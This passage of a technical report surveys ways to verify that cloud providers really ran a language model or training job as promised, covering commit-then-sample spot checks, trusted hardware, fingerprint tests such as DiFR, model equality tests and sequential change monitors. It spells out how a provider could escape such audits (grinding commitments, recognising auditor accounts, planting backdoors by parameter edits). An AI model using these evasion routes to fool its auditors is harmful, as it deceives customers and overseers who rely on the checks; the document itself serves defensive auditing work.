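### Why the draw must come after the commitment

Re-runs need the same order as the water plant checks, in which the plants had to send their fingerprints before they learned which rows the server would check. An attacker who knows the selection in advance can falsify everything else, and repeating the check will not reveal it. Learning the selection after the processing but before the commitment helps him almost as much. If he has falsified 100 of 1,000 items and the operator will re-run ten, on average one of the ten will be false, and he needs to recompute only that one before he hands in the records.

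A less obvious mistake is to calculate the selection from the commitment. This saves an exchange of messages, and nobody can know the selection until the commitment exists, but the attacker can prepare commitments in private until one selects no false items. *Seal, Then Sample* measured how long this takes, using a small language model's computation divided into pieces. Two of the 25 pieces open to selection were false, and each draw picked ten, which should catch the attacker 65 percent of the time. Over 200 trials, the attacker needed three attempts on average, and never more than 16, to find a selection with no false pieces. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so the longest trial took a fifth of a second.

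The remedy is a random number from an outside source that appears only after the commitment, such as one that a public service issues at fixed times. With the commitment fixed, the attacker escaped in 33.9 percent of 2,000 draws, close to the expected 35 percent. The operator must also accept only one commitment per item, because an attacker who has registered several can wait for the draw and then pick the one that passes. Refusing to produce the record must carry a penalty, because otherwise an attacker who sees an unfavourable draw will withhold it.

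Revealing the sample in stages creates another gap. *SciCheck* selects a total of ten segments of a model's training to check and reveals them epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Once all ten have appeared, the person training the model knows that nobody will check the rest. The paper suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer learns nothing about later selections from earlier ones. A cloud company can also learn about the sample from when a customer starts up the checking hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore recommends starting the checks only after the whole job has finished, although the customer then discovers any tampering late.

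### Origins in volunteer computing

Projects that run scientific calculations on volunteers' idle home computers faced this problem long before people rented language models. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, researchers proposed random spot checks in 1999 to catch remote computers that skipped their tasks or invented results. Sarmenta applied the idea to volunteer computing in 2001 by mixing in tasks with known answers, which reduced the error rate with little overhead.

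Here the test tasks are selected before processing, so the method works only if the volunteer cannot recognise them. *IMMACULATE*, the auditing scheme for language-model providers, uses part of this approach. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and identifies itself and demands a check only after receiving the reply and its commitment. If the provider could recognise the auditor's accounts, it could serve them honestly and cheat everyone else.

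### How much to re-run

Earlier estimates treated each check as an independent draw. An operator who never draws the same item twice does slightly better. With $N$ items, of which $k$ are altered, and a sample of $n$, the probability of finding at least one altered item is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no altered item. For 1,000 blocks of computation, the formula gives these probabilities:

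| Altered blocks | 10 re-run | 50 re-run | 100 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* also gives an approximation, $1-(1-\pi)^k$, where $\pi$ is the share of blocks that the operator re-runs. For 100 altered blocks and a share of 1 percent, it gives a 63 percent chance of re-running at least one altered block, instead of 65 percent, because it treats each altered block as having its own independent chance of selection. With one altered block, both formulas give 1 percent.

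Repeated checks improve these odds if the attacker tampers with more than one job. Someone who alters 100 of the 1,000 blocks in every job has a 96 percent chance of being caught within three jobs. If they alter only one block per job, the chance of catching them reaches 95 percent after 299 jobs. To find a single alteration, the operator can return to the old job, if its records still exist, and check different blocks each time until all have been checked.

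Each round must also have its own random sample. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* can process twelve customers' requests together and check them with a single sample, which takes much less work. But this gives only one chance to catch the provider, so counting it as twelve would overstate the protection.

An operator who knows which items matter most can improve the odds of catching manipulation of those items without doing more re-runs. For example, a company might make 10,000 payments a month, 200 of them large, and have the capacity to re-run 1,000. If it samples all payments at the same rate, it has a 10 percent chance of catching a single altered large payment. If it re-runs all 200 large payments and a random 800 of the small ones, it catches every altered large payment that a re-run can expose, while the sampling rate for small payments drops only from 10 to about 8 percent. An attacker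 might respond by altering many small payments, but if they alter 50, the chance of catching at least one is almost 99 percent.

Penalties can compensate for a low chance of detection. For an attacker who cares only about average profit, *Seal, Then Sample* gives the condition

$$a\,p\,F > g$$

where $a$ is the chance that the operator checks an item at all, $p$ the chance that a check exposes the alteration, $F$ the penalty and $g$ the gain from cheating. If every check has a 65 percent chance of success, a penalty of just over one and a half times the gain is enough. At the 1.863 percent chance of detection in the paper's own example, the penalty must be 54 times the gain, or 537 times if the operator checks only one answer in ten. The penalty also has to be enforceable. A cloud company that could lose a deposit may respond to this calculation, but a state that wants to falsify one hurricane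 forecast probably won't.

### What one flag should set off

*IMMACULATE* estimates that a check wrongly flags at most one honest answer in 100,000. At that rate, an honest provider checked 3,000 times a day would be wrongly flagged on about 3 percent of days, or about eleven times a year.

The scheme therefore rejects a provider only after four flags in a day, which would happen to an honest provider less than once in ten million days. This makes detection slower. In the earlier example of a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one flag, but only about a 35 percent chance of producing four or more. Over a month, a provider that keeps cheating is practically certain to have a day with four or more flags.

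Alternatively, the operator can respond to a single flag by re-running the same item, then its neighbours, then everything since the last clean check. This is possible only if the records still exist. *Seal, Then Sample* allows a later check of every piece against the original commitments, but only if the provider has kept the intermediate results, which the system does not require. *SciCheck* saves storage by letting the person training the model delete the segments of each epoch that were not drawn for checking, so an alarm late in the run cannot lead to a wider check of earlier epochs.

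### An auditable system for fine-tuning and inference

*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a complete system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on the customer's data) and then run it. The company keeps the model's parameters secret, so the customer cannot check the work by repeating it. Instead, AFTUNE runs the check in a trusted execution environment on the company's own machines. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, define this as protected memory in which code runs isolated from the operating system and in a way that outsiders can verify. The customer learns the result of the check but never sees the parameters.

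The protected memory in the tests held 16 gigabytes, too little for training a large language model, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks. A neural network computes layer by layer and trains step by step, so the work forms a grid of layers and steps. One block might cover four layers over eight steps. A block's outputs can be recomputed from its inputs, so the company stores only the values at the edges of the blocks and the parameters at certain steps. It sends the customer hashes of everything it stores. To check a block, the protected environment loads the stored values, confirms that they match the hashes, recomputes the block and compares the results.

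A successful re-run proves only that a block's output follows from its input, and the input could be false. But that input was also the output of a neighbouring block, and re-running that block would expose the error. The chain of blocks ends at the hash of the original model, which the company published before the contract, and at the customer's own training data. The company cannot falsify either one later, so any tampering must leave at least one block that would fail a re-run. The customer finds that block only if the random sample includes it.

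For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the recording lengthened training by 11 to 36 percent, depending mainly on the block size. It also took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples. When the finished model answered requests, recording lengthened the response time by 4 to 15 percent and took at most 4 megabytes per request.

Re-running even a small sample can take more computing time than the training itself, because the protected environment runs on ordinary processors while the training runs on graphics chips. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, training the smaller model on 2,048 examples produces roughly 130 blocks, and each takes 48 seconds to check. Checking a tenth of them takes more than ten minutes of computing, about ten times as long as the training took without AFTUNE. The company can spread the blocks over many processors, and the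 checks do not occupy the graphics chips.

For the same model and block size, the paper gives these chances of detection:

| What the company does | Blocks re-run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons a tenth of the training examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisons a tenth of the training examples | 10%, drawn only from blocks that receive training data | 97.8% |
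| Replaces the whole model in one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Alters a tenth of the parameters in one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The two rows on poisoning show how much it helps to know which blocks an attack must affect. Poisoned examples enter through the blocks that receive training data, so sampling from those blocks finds far more poisoning with half as many re-runs. The 10 percent appears to be a share of all blocks, which would cover about four-fifths of those that receive data. A customer who samples only those blocks will miss parameters that the company alters elsewhere, so some of the sample should still come from the whole grid.

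These percentages come from the sampling formula and assume that a re-run always exposes an altered block. The researchers tested that assumption separately, using two published methods for planting a backdoor by editing parameters. With both methods, the altered blocks deviated far more than unaltered ones.

### SciCheck and the training of small models

*SciCheck* applies spot checks to scientific work. A scientist first posts a blueprint that fixes the data, the model design and the training procedure. During training, the scientist commits to saved states of the model at the end of each epoch. A second scientist, the verifier, draws ten segments of 50 training steps each and re-runs them from their saved starting points. If $w$ is the list of parameters at the start of a segment, $w'$ the claimed list at the end and $\hat{w}$ the recomputed one, the error is

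$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w'\|}{\|\hat{w} - w\|}$$

The error is 0 if the re-run reproduces the claim exactly, and 1 if the scientist skipped the segment and submitted the starting parameters as the end result.

The verifier also trains a model of the same design and compares statistics of its training steps with those the scientist reports. This comparison can reveal crude tampering, but it fails against a scientist who stops training early and fills the rest of the record with copied statistics. When the researchers paired a fabricated run with an honest one, the statistical detectors gave the fabricated run the higher suspicion score at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

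The tests covered three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The spot check caught every run in which the scientist had tampered with the training steps or the data from start to finish, because every segment was false. When only part of a run was fabricated, detection depended on which segments were drawn. If a share $s$ of the run is fabricated, the probability that ten draws all miss it is at most $(1-s)^{10}$.

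| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49 percent, came from an image classifier for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, the draw missed the fabricated part. In the other, the draw hit a segment with 35 genuine steps and 15 invented ones, but its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was loose because honest re-runs of this network also vary. The complete system rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for the image classifier and none for the other two networks.

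Ten draws are too few to reliably detect manipulation of a tenth of a run. According to the paper, 29 draws would detect it 95 percent of the time and take one to four seconds of computing. But a scientist who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one segment. Ten draws have a 12 percent chance of including that segment for the image classifier, whose training has 83 segments, and a 1.5 percent chance for the network with the longest training, which has more than 600.

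The complete procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once, mostly because the verifier does its own training run. The spot check takes less than 1.5 seconds and accounted for nearly all of the procedure's benefit in these tests. By the paper's timings, re-running every segment would take about as long as one training run, which is less than the present procedure takes, and would leave no segment unchecked. The scientist would have to keep all the saved states (at most 3.8 gigabytes here) until the verifier had used them, and the verifier would still need some honest training to set the tolerance.

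The paper lists several other limits. The protocol does not require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to segments from an honest run and submit a different model. Comparing the end of each segment with the start of the next would close this gap. The researchers did not implement the ledger, and they tested only one way of fabricating a run. Others have shown that forgers can construct training records that pass this type of check with less effort than honest training takes.

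### Duplication, proofs and trusted hardware

The simplest alternative is to run everything twice. *BOINC* (2019), a platform for volunteer computing, can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their results match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third, and continues until enough results match or it reaches a set limit. This cuts the available computing power at least in half, but it checks every job, so it can detect even a single false result unless both computers return the same one.

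Re-running a sample adds a much smaller share of extra work for a large service than for a small one. *IMMACULATE* slows the provider's normal operation by 1 percent or less, although re-running a request in a trusted execution environment takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering it did. At 400 times, 3,000 checks take as long as 1.2 million ordinary requests. That is about 0.1 percent of a day's work for a service that answers a billion requests a day, but 400 times a day's work for a service that answers 3,000.

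Trusted hardware can also run the main system itself. *IMMACULATE* cites an overhead of about 20 percent for protected mode on Nvidia's H100 graphics chips. This approach covers every request, so it needs no sampling, but only certain Nvidia chips support it, and providers that use other accelerators would have to rebuild their systems. It also depends entirely on the hardware being secure. AFTUNE has the same weakness, because its re-runs prove nothing if someone breaks into the protected environment.

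A provider can also give a cryptographic proof that its computation is correct, which makes a second run unnecessary. Such proofs are still very slow to produce for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that proving one complete computation by a 1.1-billion-parameter model, limited to eight tokens of text, took 21 minutes. Proving only seven of the computation's 47 pieces took less than five minutes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, running the computation in the form that the proof requires took 13.5 hours, and proving five of 163 pieces took another 21 minutes. The customer could verify that proof in 46 seconds.

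These proofs apply to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. For the smaller model, this version chose the same next token as the original about 85 percent of the time, so a valid proof does not show that the customer received the original model's answer. The paper comes from TrueOpen, which is building a commercial network that will use the method.

Another option is to check every item using much less computation than re-running the model. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) trains small additional networks to test whether an output fits its input, and builds hidden redundancy into the output. For one image classifier, testing the fit took about 1 percent of the computation of a normal run. In tests on two image classifiers, a random false result looked more suspicious than an honest one 98 to 99 percent of the time, but a genuine result copied from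 a different image did so only 87 or 88 percent of the time. The method also depends on the attacker not knowing how the check works.

| Method | What it checks | Reported cost | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication (*BOINC*) | Every item | At least twice the computing | The same false result from both systems |
| Sampled re-runs (*Trusting What You Cannot See*) | A chosen share of blocks | 11 to 36% more training time for language models, plus the re-runs | Rare alterations |
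| Sampled requests (*IMMACULATE*) | About 3,000 requests | 1% of throughput or less, plus the re-runs | Rare alterations |
| Trusted graphics chips | Every item | About 20% | Attacks on the hardware |
| Full cryptographic proof (*Seal, Then Sample*) | Every piece of one computation | 21 minutes for a 1.1-billion-parameter model | Differences between the proven model and the original |
| Checksum-like test (Comiter and colleagues) | Every item | About 1% for part of the check | Plausible results copied from other inputs |

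The choice between re-running a sample and re-running everything should depend on the number of items and the harm that one false result could do. A provider with a billion requests a day can hardly re-run them all, and its customers mainly need to know that it is not cheating routinely, which a few thousand re-runs can establish. A weather service with two forecasts a day has much less reason to sample, because it can re-run every forecast before publication if it can afford a second trusted system.

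## Telling tampering from harmless numerical differences

A re-run is useful only if the operator can tell whether a mismatch indicates tampering. Two runs of a language model without tampering often give different results, even when they start from the same input and use the same type of chip. The tolerance for mismatches has to allow for these differences and still let the operator detect an altered model.

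*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how much repeated runs of the same model can disagree. The company's researchers gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so every answer should have been the same.

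The 1,000 answers came in 80 versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City". The most common version occurred only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match in full less than 8 percent of the time, and an operator who flagged every mismatch would raise a false alarm on more than 92 percent of honest re-runs.

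### Where the differences come from

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

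The order of the additions depends on how many customers' requests a server processes together in a batch, because the fastest way to divide the sums among the chip's cores changes with the size of the batch. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The order isn't random, and when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit.

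The order also changes with the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the model, and the software. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones.

Most of these differences are too small to change the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The model continues from that token, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

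Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. An operator who runs the same model and software on the same type of chip in both systems could accept the slowdown and check whether the results are equal. With different chips or software, the results can still differ, so the operator needs a statistical test.

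### Token-DiFR: one token by hand

*DiFR*, published in November 2025, contains two such tests. In the first, Token-DiFR, the reference system reads the prompt together with the recorded answer and calculates, at each position, which token it would have chosen after the recorded text so far. This avoids the problem of diverging answers, because a different choice at one position doesn't affect the comparison at later ones. Reading the recorded answer is also often three to five times faster than generating a new one.

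Most services use a temperature above zero, so the reference system also has to reproduce the random choices. For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. Common serving software then adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The seed determines the random numbers, so two systems with the same seed add the same numbers to their logits. Their totals can then differ only if their logits differ.

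Let $\hat{t}$ be the token that the reference system would choose and $t^*$ the token in the recorded answer. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between their totals, both computed on the reference system:

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Here is an invented example for the word after "Feynman was born in", with a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 |
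| New | 3.20 | 1.88 | 5.08 |
| Brooklyn | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 |

The reference system chooses "Queens". If the recorded answer also has "Queens", the score is 0. If it has "New", the score is 0.02, a gap that rounding could easily explain. If it has "Brooklyn", the score is 2.70. In honest runs of the model Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 10,000 measured gaps were that large.

Serving software usually excludes unlikely tokens before it makes the random choice. If the recorded token is one that the reference system would have excluded, its score is infinite. This also happens in honest runs, to about four in 10,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, presumably when a token is close to the cut-off. A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so the operator clips all scores at a maximum:

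$$s = \min(\delta, \Delta_{\max})$$

The operator then averages the clipped scores over many tokens. To learn which averages are normal, the operator runs the correct model beforehand on trusted machines, using every acceptable type of chip and software. These runs also help set the maximum. To detect models with reduced precision, the researchers recommend a maximum that 99.9 percent of the scores from these runs stay below. Detecting rare software bugs requires a higher maximum. A well-chosen maximum sometimes reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

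### Three models in nine configurations

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations, with 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens of output per configuration.

Five configurations were honest. The reference configuration used one Nvidia H200 chip, the serving software vLLM and 16-bit numbers. The other four changed the type of chip, the number of chips or the software. The remaining four configurations were altered:

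- The model's parameters had only 4 bits each. This is called 4-bit quantization, and it makes a model cheaper to run.
- The model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, had 8 bits per number.
- The temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.
- The seed was wrong.

The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. The baseline combines honest vLLM runs on different chips.

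| Tokens per batch | 4-bit parameters | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.871 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Detection takes hundreds of tokens because the altered model usually chooses the same token as the original. The 4-bit version of this model matched the reference system's choice about 93 percent of the time. Those matching tokens all score 0, so only the remaining tokens, roughly 7 percent, can provide evidence.

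The AUC of 0.999 at 300 tokens also overstates practical performance, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1 percent, the AUC at 300 tokens was 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

### When honest machines differ more than altered ones

The test did not reliably detect the higher temperature in Qwen3-30B-A3B because differences between honest machines hid it. Before clipping and without the excluded tokens, the average score was 0.02 for honest runs on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, and below 0.005 for runs at the higher temperature. The test also missed a simulated bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely ones.

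Token-DiFR detected even these small deviations within a few thousand tokens when the reference system used the same software and the same type and number of chips as the main system. An operator who wants a sensitive test should therefore make the reference system as similar to the main system as possible.

The fourth honest variant ran the model with software from the company Hugging Face instead of vLLM. Its average score was 0.06, higher than the 4-bit model's 0.05, although the 4-bit model produced more excluded tokens. The researchers considered this difference too large to treat as harmless, so they left the variant out of the baseline for their main results on this model. When they included it, the test still detected 4-bit parameters but had difficulty detecting the 8-bit cache. They acknowledge that each user has to decide which differences are acceptable. Allowing larger differences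 in the baseline makes small manipulations harder to detect.

Other ways of combining the scores can help. When the researchers counted only the very largest scores, the AUC for the simulated bug reached 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. They recommend using several measures together, because adjusting an altered system's temperature can make it match the original on a single average such as cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the chosen tokens were.

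All these experiments changed how the model processed the whole answer. An attacker who replaces a single word in an honest answer would be much harder to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the recommended maximum per token is about 0.12, so one false token in a 300-token answer raises the average by at most 0.0004. The operator could instead flag every answer that contains an excluded token, which would catch many implausible replacements. But if four in 10,000 honest tokens are excluded, this would also flag about 11 percent of honest 300-token answers.

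### Activation-DiFR: comparing the internal state

For each token, a language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These differ slightly between an altered and an unaltered model even when both choose the same token. Activation-DiFR, the second test in *DiFR*, uses these differences to check for tampering.

A list of activations has 4,096 numbers or more, so sending it for every token would take too much data. The main system therefore sends a compressed version, a fingerprint. Both systems use an agreed seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which turns the list of activations $a$ into a much shorter list. The reference system does the same with its own activations $\hat{a}$, and the operator measures the distance between the two results:

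$$d = \|Pa - P\hat{a}\|$$

Each number in the fingerprint is a weighted sum of all the activations. The fingerprint has only eight numbers instead of 4,096, but this kind of random compression approximately preserves distances, so two lists of activations that were far apart usually remain far apart.

For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough for an AUC of 0.9997. The AUC restricted to false alarm rates below 1 percent was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. The 8-bit cache needed about 16 tokens.

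The amount of data needed for detection depends on the hardware. When both systems used H200 chips, detecting the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 took about 0.3 bytes per token, because the main system had to send fingerprints for only some of the tokens. When the main system used an A100 and the reference system an H200, it took 7.25 bytes per token. TOPLOC, an earlier method that sends the largest activations, needed 32 bytes per token in that case.

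Activation-DiFR doesn't need a shared seed for choosing tokens, but it also doesn't check whether the model chose them. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model, and send fingerprints that match. This wouldn't help a provider trying to save money, because it would still have to run the correct model, but it would work for someone who wants to falsify an answer and doesn't mind the expense. To detect falsified answers, the operator also needs Token-DiFR, which checks whether the model would have chosen those tokens.

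### What an outside customer can check

Both tests require the model's parameters, so a company can run the tests on its own systems, but customers can run them only on models whose parameters are public. Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. The researchers did not test it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them.

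At temperature zero there are no random choices to reproduce, so a customer can run Token-DiFR without the provider's help. In November 2025, the researchers tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the scores with those of their own runs at different precisions. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version that the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the original.

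Higher scores did not necessarily mean a worse model. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older version of the standard text that surrounds each customer's prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A low score at temperature zero does not prove that a provider is honest, because it could use the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

### Model Equality Testing

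Without a shared seed, a customer can still check whether two systems give the same answers with the same frequencies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which also serves to compare data sources. It requires a way to score how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token:

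$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the term for position $i$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. If each word is one token, "The valve is open" and "The valve is closed" score 3 because their first three tokens match. To set the threshold, the customer repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and records how much they differ by chance.

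This measure needs little data, but it can miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose an unaltered model answers "valve open" half the time and "pump closed" the other half, while an altered model answers "valve closed" and "pump open" equally often. Each word appears at each position as often as before, so the measured difference is zero even though every answer from the altered model is wrong.

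The main simulations used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia text, and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. The altered models had reduced precision or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the median power was 77.4 percent. At least one of two independent tests would catch a typical alteration about 95 percent of the time, but the chance of a false alarm would also rise to almost 10 percent. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

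The test also detected further training more than half the time when a model had made just one pass through 1,000 training examples. It detected the substitution of a different model every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it did so about 75 percent of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of the services. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, chance alone would explain fewer than one. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's services differed from the original model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

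Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The researchers disclose the connection and say they did not share the work with any provider before publication. A flagged service differed from the published model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Providers may have had legitimate reasons for the difference, such as reducing costs, but at the time only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that affect the answers.

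### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompt several times, so a provider might recognise the test and answer it with the correct model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service and works with ordinary questions.

For each prompt, the customer also generates many answers on a trusted copy of the model, typically 100. The copy then scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each chosen token stood. If an answer has four tokens, and the copy ranked them first, first, third and first, the score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks:

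$$\frac{\ln 1 + \ln 1 + \ln 3 + \ln 1}{4} \approx 0.27$$

Zhu and colleagues chose this score after comparing five candidates, because it separated altered models from originals best.

Next, the customer ranks the service's answer by score among the 100 answers from the copy. If 62 of them score lower, its position is 0.62, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model, every position between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the positions should spread evenly over many prompts.

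The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. Let $r_1$ to $r_n$ be the $n$ positions, sorted from lowest to highest. In a perfectly even spread, the $i$-th would be $e_i = (i-0.5)/n$. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between the two, plus a small constant:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts with positions 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the test statistic is 0.02. For positions 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.61, which exceeds the threshold of about 0.43 for a 5 percent false alarm rate. In the second case, the service keeps choosing tokens that the original model considers less likely. A real test would use many more prompts.

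Zhu and colleagues tested whether the method could detect reduced precision, hidden instructions that disabled safety rules, further training, and complete replacement of the model. With the same number of requests, it had higher statistical power than Model Equality Testing in all these settings, and also when the provider used the altered model for only some requests. However, according to *DiFR*, the method could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, whereas Token-DiFR could do so within a few thousand tokens.

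| Test | What the operator needs | Output examined | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Parameters, seed and token-choice procedure | 300 tokens | AUC of 0.999 for 4-bit parameters |
| Activation-DiFR | Parameters and fingerprints from the main system | 2 tokens | AUC of 0.9997 for 4-bit parameters |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Median power of 77.4% |
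| Rank-based test | Parameters and about 100 trusted answers per prompt | One answer per prompt | Higher power than Model Equality Testing |

The figures come from different experiments and measure different things, so they do not give an exact ranking. Still, the two tests that use information from inside the main system needed far less output. An organisation that checks its own systems can usually obtain that information and has little reason to use a weaker test.

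### Kimi K2 and the Anthropic bugs

Different companies' versions of the same model can behave quite differently. Several companies offer Kimi K2, a model whose parameters its developer, Moonshot AI, has published. In 2025, Moonshot AI compared how these versions handled tool calls, which are a model's requests to run other software, such as a search engine. *DiFR* reports that some versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version. Because the comparison used rough statistics about tool calls, it gives reason to doubt the quality of these services but doesn't establish what caused the differences or whether anyone intended them.

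The other incident was a fault in Anthropic's own service. *DiFR*, which has a co-author at Anthropic, reports that a bug systematically prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, although it substantially reduced the quality of the answers. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

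A working reference system would have kept choosing the tokens that the faulty one skipped, so Token-DiFR should detect a bug like this. Only Anthropic could have run Token-DiFR on its models, because their parameters are secret. Customers could have compared the service's answers with ones they had saved earlier, which Gao and colleagues suggest as another use of their own test.

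## Watching for change over time

The bug at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks, and a patient attacker may work for months. A monitor that runs that long has to repeat its test, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. If an operator tests a weather station with unmanipulated data every day, at a 1 percent false alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 97 percent.

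*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) measured this effect on change detectors from a standard software library. One of them, KSWIN, repeatedly applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the latest data. In 97 percent of 10,000 simulated data streams, KSWIN with its default settings raised an alarm before anything had changed.

A sequential test accumulates evidence from day to day and sets its threshold for the whole monitoring period. The operator could instead apply the Bonferroni correction to the 365 daily tests, but this would cover only one year, and each day's test would still ignore the evidence from earlier days.

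### The CUSUM rule

The best-known sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each reading $x_t$, the monitor compares how likely that reading is under the manipulated distribution $Q$ and under the honest distribution $P$. It adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{Q(x_t)}{P(x_t)}\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Because $S_t$ cannot fall below zero, a long honest period doesn't offset evidence of a later attack. FedRR's running total of ranks follows the same rule.

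For the earlier station, whose difference from its neighbours has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the logarithm is $0.5x - 0.125$ if the operator wants to detect a shift of half a degree. Differences of 1.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 °C would not stand out in a daily test. They add 0.475, −0.325, 0.325 and 0.625 to the total, which rises to 0.475, falls to 0.15, then rises to 0.475 and 1.1.

Let $g$ be the average number of periods between false alarms that the operator wants. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), a threshold of $\ln g$ guarantees at least that. The average delay before the monitor detects a real change is approximately

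$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln g}{D(Q \,\|\, P)}$$

The reason, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), is that each manipulated observation adds $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ units of evidence on average, and the monitor needs $\ln g$ units.

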